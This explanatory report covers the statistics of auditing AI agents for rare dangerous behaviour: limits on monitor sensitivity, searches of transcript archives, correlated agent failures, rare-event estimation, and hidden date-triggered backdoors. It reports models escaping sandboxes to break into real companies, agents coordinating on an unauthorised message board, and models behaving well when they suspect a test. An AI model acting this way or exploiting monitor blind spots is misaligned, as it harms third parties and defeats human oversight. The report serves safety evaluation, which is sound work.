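METR is partly concerned that a model may recognise a test and behave well during it. Anthropic's scenarios were artificial, many of them written by AI, and METR expected that models could tell. If dangerous behaviour appears only when a model believes nobody is testing it, more artificial tests increase N but not s.

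METR also pointed to minor cases of misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed but that had turned up elsewhere. METR did not treat them as signs of coherent hidden goals, but a known miss is direct evidence about the assessment's sensitivity, unlike a clean result. METR thought there might be other uncaught behaviours, some of them possibly worse. It also complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would have counted against its conclusion.

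METR agreed only partially with Anthropic's argument that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals when it reviewed the February version of Anthropic's report, but agreed fully when it reviewed the March version. Its rating on hiding was "Uncertain" both times.

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The chance that a major incident would have been noticed in that time is also unknown. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system during a test, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. The break-in doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public use, but it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for longer than the few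 weeks METR was relying on.

METR returned to the subject in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but redacted nothing. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

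### Anthropic's search for break-ins

Anthropic found the January break-in through a series of searches that began after an accident at OpenAI. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and that within a day it had found three incidents.

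The three incidents involved six runs. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to break into a fictional target. A configuration error had left internet access enabled.

- In four runs of one test, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
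- In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Harms like these go unnoticed unless someone looks for them, so a count based on complaints would have been zero.

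In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR for an independent investigation, Anthropic staff found a set of test runs that had also had internet access but that the July search had left out, and a scan of that set revealed the fourth incident. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its intended target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test kept it running. It found the open internet, broke into a third party's system and gained administrator access, and stopped only when its computing budget ran out.

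Anthropic then ran the search of 481 million transcripts described earlier, which covered training environments and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and, Anthropic says, no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding four out of four sounds like a perfect score, but it is a very short test. The lower bound on the search's sensitivity is the value of s at which a run of four successes has a 5% chance:

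s^4 = 0.05, so s = 0.05^(1/4) = 47%

A search that misses half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. If the search found all seven runs, counting them separately would raise the bound to 65%, but four of them repeated one test against one company and hardly count as separate evidence. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the wider search, so the search will tend to do better on them than on incidents nobody has thought of.

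If 47% is still the right lower limit, the bound of 3 ÷ s allows for about six more incidents among the 481 million transcripts. (This combines two 95% bounds, so it holds with only about 90% confidence.) Six is a small number for an archive of that size, and the search was useful in lowering the possible total that far. But the figure covers only incidents like the four known ones. If a model had done damage inside Anthropic's own systems without going online, the first scan would have found no sign of it, and Claude would never have reviewed the transcript.

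The July search missed the fourth incident because its transcript was not among the 141,006 runs reviewed. The search found all three incidents now known to be in those runs, and a better model reading the same runs would also have missed the fourth. Anthropic discovered the gap in coverage only because it was preparing material for someone else. The company has explained that it relied on an automated agent to search for the relevant runs because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

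Anthropic also used the incidents to test newer safeguards. Its new offline monitors for sabotage and recklessness would have caught two of the three incidents it tried them on, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode also caught two out of three. That result is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere between 14% and 98%.

METR could provide an outside check on the searches. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR's investigation was announced on September 9, with an initial term of eight weeks that the two sides can extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term would have ended in early November if it began with the announcement, but METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.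 Its November 5 report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* For now, the claim that there were no further incidents rests on Anthropic's own search.

### Searching the same transcripts again

AI companies have an advantage over hospitals in rechecking old cases. A hospital can run new software on old mammograms, as the Norwegian researchers did, but a scan it flags doesn't settle whether the woman had cancer at the time, because nobody can go back and take a biopsy. A transcript records the agent's commands and their results, so someone reading it months later can often work out what the agent did from the transcript alone. A company can therefore search its whole archive again whenever it has a better monitor or a new idea of what to look for, and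 may find cases it missed before.

A company can also use the archive to reassess a case it has already found. In July Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. By September it had studied the transcripts more closely and withdrawn that view. Among other things, it restarted the research model from various points in its transcript. The model had originally stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but in most of the restarted runs it carried on, so the original stop may have been luck.

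Searching again lowers the upper limit on the number of dangerous transcripts only if the new search misses different cases. Suppose each search has a sensitivity of 50%. One search that finds nothing is compatible with up to 6 dangerous transcripts. If a second search also finds nothing, and it misses cases independently of the first, the combined sensitivity is 75% and the limit falls to 4. If it misses the same cases, the limit stays at 6 however often the company repeats it. Running the same model with the same instructions over the archive every month would therefore barely lower the limit. Using a different model helps more, and so does searching for something else, such as unusual network traffic instead of suspicious reasoning.

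An archive can also be incomplete or contain false records. The unlogged agents described earlier left no records to search, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined in that case had been spoofed.

### When agents fail together

The bound of 3 ÷ N assumes the N cases are independent. Transcripts from AI agents usually aren't, because thousands of them may come from copies of one model working on similar tasks. If one copy reacts badly to a situation, others in the same situation probably will too. The four Opus 4.7 runs all attacked the same company. When Anthropic later built an imitation of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs.

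Agents can also influence each other directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack had coordinated for several days on an unauthorised message board. According to noze's account, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Because the agents coordinated, those 700 cannot be counted as separate failures. For the same reason, finding nothing in 1,200 transcripts from a group like that would be much weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing in 1,200 transcripts from unrelated agents.

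Suppose 10 million transcripts are divided into 10,000 groups of 1,000. Most groups contain no severe transcripts, but in a bad group one transcript in ten is severe. If the monitor catches at least one severe transcript in every bad group, the absence of alarms means there are at most about 3 bad groups, by the rule of three, with 300 severe transcripts between them. If the monitor instead has a 90% chance of missing every severe transcript in a bad group, there could be as many as 30 bad groups without an alarm. The bound is then 3,000 severe transcripts, compared with 30 if the same monitor faced independent cases.

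Survey statisticians have a general formula for this. Let k be the size of each group and r the correlation between two cases in the same group. For rare events, r is roughly the chance that a second case in the group produces a true alarm, given that one already has. If the cases were independent, the variance of the number of alarms in a group would be k times the variance for one case. Correlation adds a term r for each of the k × (k − 1) ordered pairs, which makes the variance larger by a factor called the design effect:

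design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × r

effective number of cases = N ÷ design effect

With groups of 1,000 transcripts and a within-group correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1, or 100.9, so the 10 million transcripts are equivalent to about 99,000 independent ones. The next table gives the equivalent number for other correlations, and the number of severe transcripts compatible with no true alarm at a sensitivity of 10%.

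| Correlation within groups of 1,000 | 10 million transcripts count as | Severe transcripts compatible with no true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 30 |
| 0.001 | 5 million | 60 |
| 0.01 | 910,000 | 330 |
| 0.1 | 99,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.001, which would be hard to detect, halves the value of the record. With a correlation of 1, each group counts as a single case.

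The formula is exact for the variance but approximate for the bound, which depends on the chance of seeing no alarms at all. That chance can differ between two patterns of failure with the same correlation. The formula works almost perfectly for the bad groups in the example. But if the rate of severe transcripts varied smoothly from group to group, following a beta distribution, a correlation of 0.1 would make the record worth about 430,000 cases, about four times as many as the formula gives.

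The greater difficulty is that nobody has published the correlation for any company's agents, or the right way to group their transcripts. They could be grouped by user, type of task or a flawed instruction they share. OpenAI traced some of its agents' workarounds to a developer's prompt that had unintentionally encouraged them. Revising the prompt made the behaviour rarer across all the agents that received it, as expected if their failures had been correlated.

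### When the model changes

All the copies of one model version form their own group, so each new version starts a new group with no record on the day of its release. If the 10 million quiet transcripts came from five successive versions in equal shares, only 2 million concern the newest. At a sensitivity of 10%, the upper limit on its rate of severe transcripts is then 15 in a million, compared with 3 in a million if all 10 million had come from it. Over its next 10 million transcripts, that higher limit allows for 150 severe cases instead of 30.

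Transcripts from older versions still provide some evidence about a new model, since successive models share much of their training. An assessor could count each old transcript as, say, a tenth of a new one, which would make the record worth 2.8 million transcripts. This fraction is a judgement, and companies and their reviewers may disagree about it. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that its alignment was unlikely to be dramatically different. METR, which had seen confidential information about how the two models differed, replied that the changes were plausibly large enough that the older model's behaviour could not provide strong assurance about the newer one. In its review of the February version, METR had asked for experiments showing that changes of similar size had not affected such behaviour in the past.

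Later results support METR's caution. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes the Siren test, in which Anthropic deliberately left a flaw in the closed environment where an agent was doing routine maintenance. Login details or files that could help with the task were outside it. Anthropic tested six models in more than 1,700 scenarios. Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the four newest models in 0.6% to 1.6%.

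In this case the rate fell, which was an improvement, but Anthropic's researchers had trouble explaining why. If a rate can fall by a factor of 16 or more within a few versions for reasons that developers don't fully understand, they can't assume that it will never rise by as much. A long record of finding nothing in older versions would not warn them of such a rise.

The low rates may be partly a result of the test itself. The four newest models raised the possibility that they were being tested in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% to 36% for the two older ones. The researchers don't know whether the newer models were cautious because of their training or because they suspected a test.

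Replacing a monitor raises the same question about sensitivity, because the new monitor may be better overall and still miss something the old one caught. Companies often build monitors from their latest models, so p and s can change in the same week. The earlier limit on p × s then applies to neither the new agent nor the new monitor. Running the new monitor on the archived transcripts would at least show how it compares with the old one, but only on the behaviour of agents the company has already replaced.

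## Estimating how often a model acts dangerously from smaller samples

A record without alarms can't separate prevalence from sensitivity, but a company can estimate the prevalence directly by running a model many times on test inputs and counting how often it does something dangerous. That estimate gives no information about the monitor. To predict how many dangerous cases will get past the monitor, the company also needs a miss rate, for example from planted cases:

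expected misses = number of cases × prevalence × miss rate

With 50 million transcripts a week, a prevalence of one in a million and a miss rate of 10%, the company should expect five misses a week. Both rates must be for the same kind of harm, so a miss rate for leaked passwords can't be combined with a prevalence for sabotage.

In most of these tests, another model, the judge, classifies outputs as dangerous or harmless, so its errors affect the estimate. A judge that detects only half of the dangerous outputs halves the estimate. If the judge misses the same kinds of dangerous output as the monitor, the estimate leaves out the cases that the monitor will miss. False alarms can distort the result even more. If one output in a million is dangerous and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real case, so people have to check the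 flagged outputs before anyone uses the count.

### What plain sampling costs

The simplest method is to run the model n times and count the dangerous outputs. If each run has probability p of producing one, the expected count is n × p, and for rare events its standard deviation is about the square root of that. The relative standard error is therefore

1 ÷ √(n × p)

Estimating the probability of a dangerous output with an error of 10% requires observing 100 such outputs. If the probability is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. At 10 cents per run, the estimate would cost $10 million, and the company would need a new one for every new model. The rule of three would require three million runs with no dangerous outputs, but it gives only an upper limit.

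Even billions of samples can give an imprecise estimate of a rare event's probability. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, discuss a benchmark that used 4.3 billion samples to establish its true probabilities. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur about four times in that many samples, giving a relative error of 48%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) adds that ordinary sampling produces so few failures that developers have little data for training a model to predict which runs are heading towards failure.

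Still, plain sampling can reveal failures that a single test would miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. For each request, it compared the answer a model gave when it always chose the most likely next word with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

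| Model | Requests that got a harmful answer in a single try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In a standard test with one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B would have appeared safe on more than 98% of these requests, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 answers each. For each of the other requests, the probability of a harmful answer could still be as high as one in 3,300, even though none appeared in 10,000 answers.

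### Extrapolating from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to predict how often a model will act dangerously at a larger scale. The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the dangerous behaviour. A model may refuse two queries on the first try, even though one would produce dangerous instructions once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain queries with higher probabilities than any in the test.

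To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line through them by least squares:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The reason for using a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, and the line is approximately right for one of them, the Gumbel.

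To find the level that only one query in n exceeds, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, then convert it back to a probability:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the last three rows of this table.

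| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% |

No query in the test would fail more than about once in 10,000 tries, but among a million queries there should be one that fails about once in 15. If the second measurement were wrong by a factor of about three, the prediction for 100,000 queries could be anywhere from 0.3% to 6.4%.

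Jones and colleagues, nearly all at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude generated 100,000 queries for each substance. The team made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from up to 90,000. Predictions of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the forecast went from 900 queries to 90,000. The predictions were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

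The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A planner therefore can't treat a tenfold error as the worst case.

For most of these tests, the team measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes a single calculation. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled up to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would fail more than half the time. Forecasts were also fairly accurate for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 5 percentage points, but choosing an answer on a questionnaire is very different from acting as an agent.

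These tests all covered at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to 50 million transcripts would mean covering nearly five. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but in another of their experiments the forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew the further ahead they forecast.

For an audit team, the most useful forecast is what Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

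1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The forecast risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. A team could use the forecast to judge when to expect the first real case, and use the list of worst queries to decide which kinds of work need closer review. The forecast can't identify the dangerous transcript once it occurs.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a forum post, describes a different kind of extrapolation. The tester blends the model with an altered version that fails often, measures the failure rate at several blends, and extends the trend back to the unaltered model. The tester needs only a pass or fail for each run, so the method could suit long conversations and perhaps agents. The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line, but the post describes this trend as an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere.

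### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids the wait for rare failures by drawing samples from a distribution in which they are common, then correcting for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of output x under the original model and Q(x) its probability under an altered one. Let h(x) be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. With k samples from the altered model,

estimate = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × P(x) ÷ Q(x)

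The ratio P(x) ÷ Q(x) is the sample's weight. Like the weights in audits by score, it corrects for uneven sampling, so an output that the altered model makes more common counts for less.

In this invented example, the original model can give two kinds of harmful answer.

| Harmful answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a million | 20% | 0.000005 |
| B | 9 in a million | 0.1% | 0.009 |

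In 1,000 samples from the altered model, the tester should expect about 200 A's and one B. The weights add up to 0.001 for the A's and 0.009 for the B, and dividing the total by 1,000 gives the correct answer of 10 in a million. If A were the only harmful answer, 1,000 samples would be enough to estimate its probability to within about 6%, while plain sampling would need more than 200 million for the same precision.

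There is a 37% chance that the 1,000 samples include no B. The estimate would then be about 1 in a million, a tenth of the true rate, and the 200 A's would make it look reliable. The formula is correct on average only because other runs would contain two or three B's and give estimates that are far too high. The altered model has to produce every kind of harmful answer that the original can, and preferably not much less often than the original does.

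Work on this problem in language models started with Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used very small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one, two or four layers, and gave them strings of tokens drawn independently at random. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token picked in advance. Depending on the token, the probability of this happening on a random input was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times, which gave plain sampling less than an even chance of producing even the most common of these events once.

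Wu and Hilton altered the inputs instead of the model. One method sampled input tokens more often if they seemed to push the model towards the target output, while another replaced tokens step by step to move towards inputs that triggered it. A third method split the model's final internal state for each input into two parts, then combined parts from different inputs, turning n samples into n² artificial ones. The first two methods, both forms of importance sampling, did best, recombining internal states came next, and plain sampling was among the worst.

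That ranking depends partly on how Wu and Hilton compared the methods. As Parulekar and Liu point out, Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that triggered them.

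Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to larger models and complete answers. To make a harmful version of a model, they recorded its internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, took the average difference, and added a multiple of that difference to its activity as it wrote. They then brought the altered model closer to the original by mixing the two or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

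The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would have about a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. However, the team checked its results against 10,000 plain samples per request, so it could not directly verify estimates of much smaller probabilities, such as a published one of 5 in a trillion.

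The method also showed that the chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer. For the worst rewrite, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28%. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. To address this, the team estimated the chance for many wordings and applied extreme value theory to the results. Estimates from 30% of the rewritten requests gave good predictions of the worst cases among the other 70%.

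Long agent transcripts would be much harder, because the weight of an answer is the product of one ratio for every token, so small differences accumulate. Suppose the two models' probabilities for each token differ by about 1%, independently and in either direction. For answers of 200 tokens, 100 weighted samples are as informative as about 98 unweighted ones. For transcripts of 100,000 tokens, the weights vary so much that it takes about 22,000 weighted samples to match one unweighted sample. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before replying, though they describe how to extend the formula to conversations.

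Before release, a developer could use importance sampling to estimate the rate of a specific danger, such as an agent deleting files after a particular kind of request. The audit team could read the harmful outputs in the sample, which are far more common than in live traffic, and correct the judge's mistakes. Outside auditors would need access to the model's weights. The estimate covers only the requests tested, so the team would still have to find out how often such requests occur in real work.

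### Splitting promising runs

Splitting methods divide a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a one-in-a-million failure requires a run to pass six stages, and one run in ten passes each stage, then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in a million

A tester can start many runs, discard those that fail the first stage, copy the rest to restore the original number, and repeat this at each later stage. Under ideal conditions, 5,400 runs at each stage, or about 32,000 partial runs in total, would estimate the final probability to within 10%. Without this method, the same precision would take 100 million complete runs.

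The difficulty is knowing which runs are getting closer to failure. The ideal signal would be the probability that a run will eventually fail. But as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out, that probability at the start of the run is what the tester is trying to estimate, so practical methods have to use a rougher signal.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a splitting method from physics simulations. It works on answers as the model writes them:

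1. Start N answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend all of them to a checkpoint.
3. Sort the partial answers into groups that seem about equally likely to end in failure.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Copy answers in small groups and drop some from large ones, then share each group's total weight equally among its places.
5. Continue to the next checkpoint. At the end, add up the weights of the harmful answers.

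For example, suppose 2 of 100 partial answers look promising, meaning closer to failure. Their total weight of 0.02 is now split across 50 places, at 0.0004 each, while the other 98 answers are reduced to 50, with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the promising answers turn out harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. One harmful answer from the other group would raise it to about 2.2%.

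The estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, but poor groups make it less precise. Liu and colleagues first grouped partial answers by the model's internal activity, because a short fragment rarely contains anything visibly harmful, and later grouped them by the judge's score.

They tested the method on toxic endings to children's stories, using a model with only 33 million parameters, and on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The next table shows the results for one story opening, for which the estimated probability of a toxic ending from plain sampling was 1.24 in 100,000. A gain of 2 means the method needs half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision.

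| Way of grouping the partial answers | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|
| Average activity in layer 4, then the judge's score | 2.16 |
| Latest activity in layer 3 and the final layer, then the judge's score | 2.02 |
| Latest activity in layer 3, then the judge's score | 1.01 |
| Judge's score throughout | 0.38 |
| Random groups | 0.18 |

The best version roughly halved the number of samples needed, but a bad choice of groups did worse than plain sampling. A tester facing a new kind of failure would not know in advance which result to expect.

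Liu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, on which the two best versions came within 1% and 4% of the reference probability. But those figures compare the average of 40 runs with a reference that contained only about 13 toxic endings. Each run used 14,336 samples, and the standard deviation of the runs' estimates was larger than the probability itself. With that much noise, such close agreement is partly luck. The best version would need about 3.7 million samples to estimate the probability to within 10%, compared with 8 million for plain sampling.

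In the same table, Angell's method varied more from run to run than plain sampling would have. The original study found a 10-to-20-fold saving with the method, but this comparison used a different task and a much smaller model, and the developers of a competing method ran it.

The published results for Llama cover failures with probabilities from 0.25% to 3.8%, which are not especially rare. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, Weighted Ensemble sampling was no more precise than plain sampling on the two more common failures. It was about five times as efficient on the rarest, but that figure is based on only five repetitions. This pattern makes sense because splitting can save little when ordinary runs already fail often.

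This method draws every sample from the original model, so a company can reuse the samples if it changes its definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story to cover over six times as many stories, their estimates mostly stayed within a few percent of the reference. Estimates from two methods that had targeted their sampling at the original definition were about 60% too low. Audit teams often discover a new kind of harm after a test is over, and reusing the samples would let them estimate its prevalence without starting again.

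Using the method on agents would require copying their environment as well as the text. If an agent has already changed files or sent requests to a server, each copy of the run needs its own copy of those files and that server, in the state they had reached at that point.

### When a wrong estimate is too low or too high

An estimate that is ten times too low and one that is ten times too high are equally wrong as ratios, but they lead to different decisions. Parulekar and Liu developed a way of scoring estimates that takes this into account. For a true probability r and an estimate e, the loss is

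∫ from r to e of (t − r) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The integral adds up the distance from the true value over every value between it and the estimate, with more weight on values near zero as α increases. The tiny constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. When α is 1.5, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate have the same loss. When α is 2, a tenfold underestimate has 4.8 times the loss of a tenfold overestimate, and a hundredfold underestimate has 26 times the loss of a hundredfold overestimate.

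Parulekar and Liu also built a splitting method that works on a model's internal activity instead of its text. They compared it with Wu and Hilton's methods on the same small transformers, and the ranking depended on α, which sets the relative weight of underestimates and overestimates in the loss. With equal weights, their method had the lowest loss on two of the three models and practically tied with the recombination method on the third. When underestimates had more weight, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

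Whether a safety team should prefer overestimates depends on what it does with the estimate. For the company whose agents perform a million actions a week, one of them harmful, the table shows what happens if the team uses a wrong prevalence to decide how many reviews to do. Each missed harmful action costs the company $1 million, and each review costs $10.

| Estimated prevalence | Reviews a week | Harmful actions caught | Reviews plus expected losses |
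|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (too low) | 1,200 | 49% | $526,000 |
| 1 in a million (correct) | 11,700 | 77% | $349,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (too high) | 66,800 | 93% | $735,000 |

Here the overestimate costs more, because the company pays for 55,000 unnecessary reviews a week. Using a score with α at 2 would lead this team to choose the wrong method. But a method that errs on the high side is safer for deciding whether to release a model at all, because if an underestimate leads a company to release a model that causes irreversible damage, no saving on reviews can make up for it.

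Parulekar and Liu call their method diagnostic and warn that its estimates don't certify a model as safe. One reason is that the method does its splitting in the model's internal activity, so it may find patterns of activity that no real text could produce.

### Triggers that the sample doesn't contain

All of these methods assume that the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. Wording alone can change a probability a millionfold, so even ordinary differences between the test and real work can matter. The problem is harder when a model behaves differently in one specific situation.

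Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on his research with Wu and others, describes a model that privately checks what year it is. Until 2032 it does exactly what its developers want, and from then on it does something completely different. Let w be the share of inputs that convince the model that the year has come. Then

prevalence = (1 − w) × prevalence before 2032 + w × prevalence from 2032

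In a test on today's documents, w is zero. An estimate of one in a billion could be correct through the end of 2031 and too low by a factor of up to a billion on January 1, 2032.

More data of the same kind would not help. Extrapolation would follow the trend in the model's ordinary failures, which are unrelated to the date. Importance sampling could draw harmful answers from an altered model, but after applying the importance weights, the estimate would correctly be that the original model almost never gives such answers to today's inputs. Splitting works only if some runs look closer to failure than others, and there may be no such difference until the trigger appears.

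Hilton argues that changing the dates in the test documents may not be enough, because a capable model could notice other details that don't fit, such as an implausible president, and conclude that it is being tested. Some triggers may be practically impossible to construct. A hash function, for example, turns any text into a string of digits that is easy to calculate but very hard to work backwards from. If a model misbehaved only when its input hashed to a long row of zeros, testers could quickly check whether a given input was a trigger, but they would have no efficient way to find one.

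Hilton's partial solution is to randomise the details that testers can't get right. They don't know who will be president in 2032, so they vary the name, along with everything else that might give the test away, in the hope that some combination will pass as genuine. If a document has to get five details right, and each random choice has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, only one document in 3.2 million would pass. A test with 100,000 documents would have about a 3% chance of including one. A method that could estimate very small probabilities might still detect the trigger, because testers would need only a distribution that contains it, not the exact input.

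For this to work, the method would have to use the model's internals. Hilton imagines finding three neurons that each detect a different detail, and working out that the model would misbehave if all three fired together, without ever finding an input that makes them do so. Nobody has shown that this is possible in a full-sized language model. The recombination method that he and Wu tested uses only the network's final layer, and it did worse than importance sampling in their comparison. His group has since turned to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

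Even then, the testers have to suspect that the date might matter. When an audience member asked how anyone would find a distribution that contains the trigger, Hilton replied with the example of randomised names. He had already acknowledged that training a model against bad behaviour has a similar limit, because developers have to think of plausible situations in which it might occur.

An audit team should not put a probability from such a randomised test into the formula for expected misses, because the one in 3.2 million is how often the testers' random choices happened to be convincing, not how often real inputs will be convincing. A credible sign of a trigger, whatever its probability, is a reason to fix the model or withhold it. If the test finds no sign, the team still needs to use some of its reviews for randomly chosen transcripts from new kinds of work, since those are the most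 likely to contain situations the test left out.
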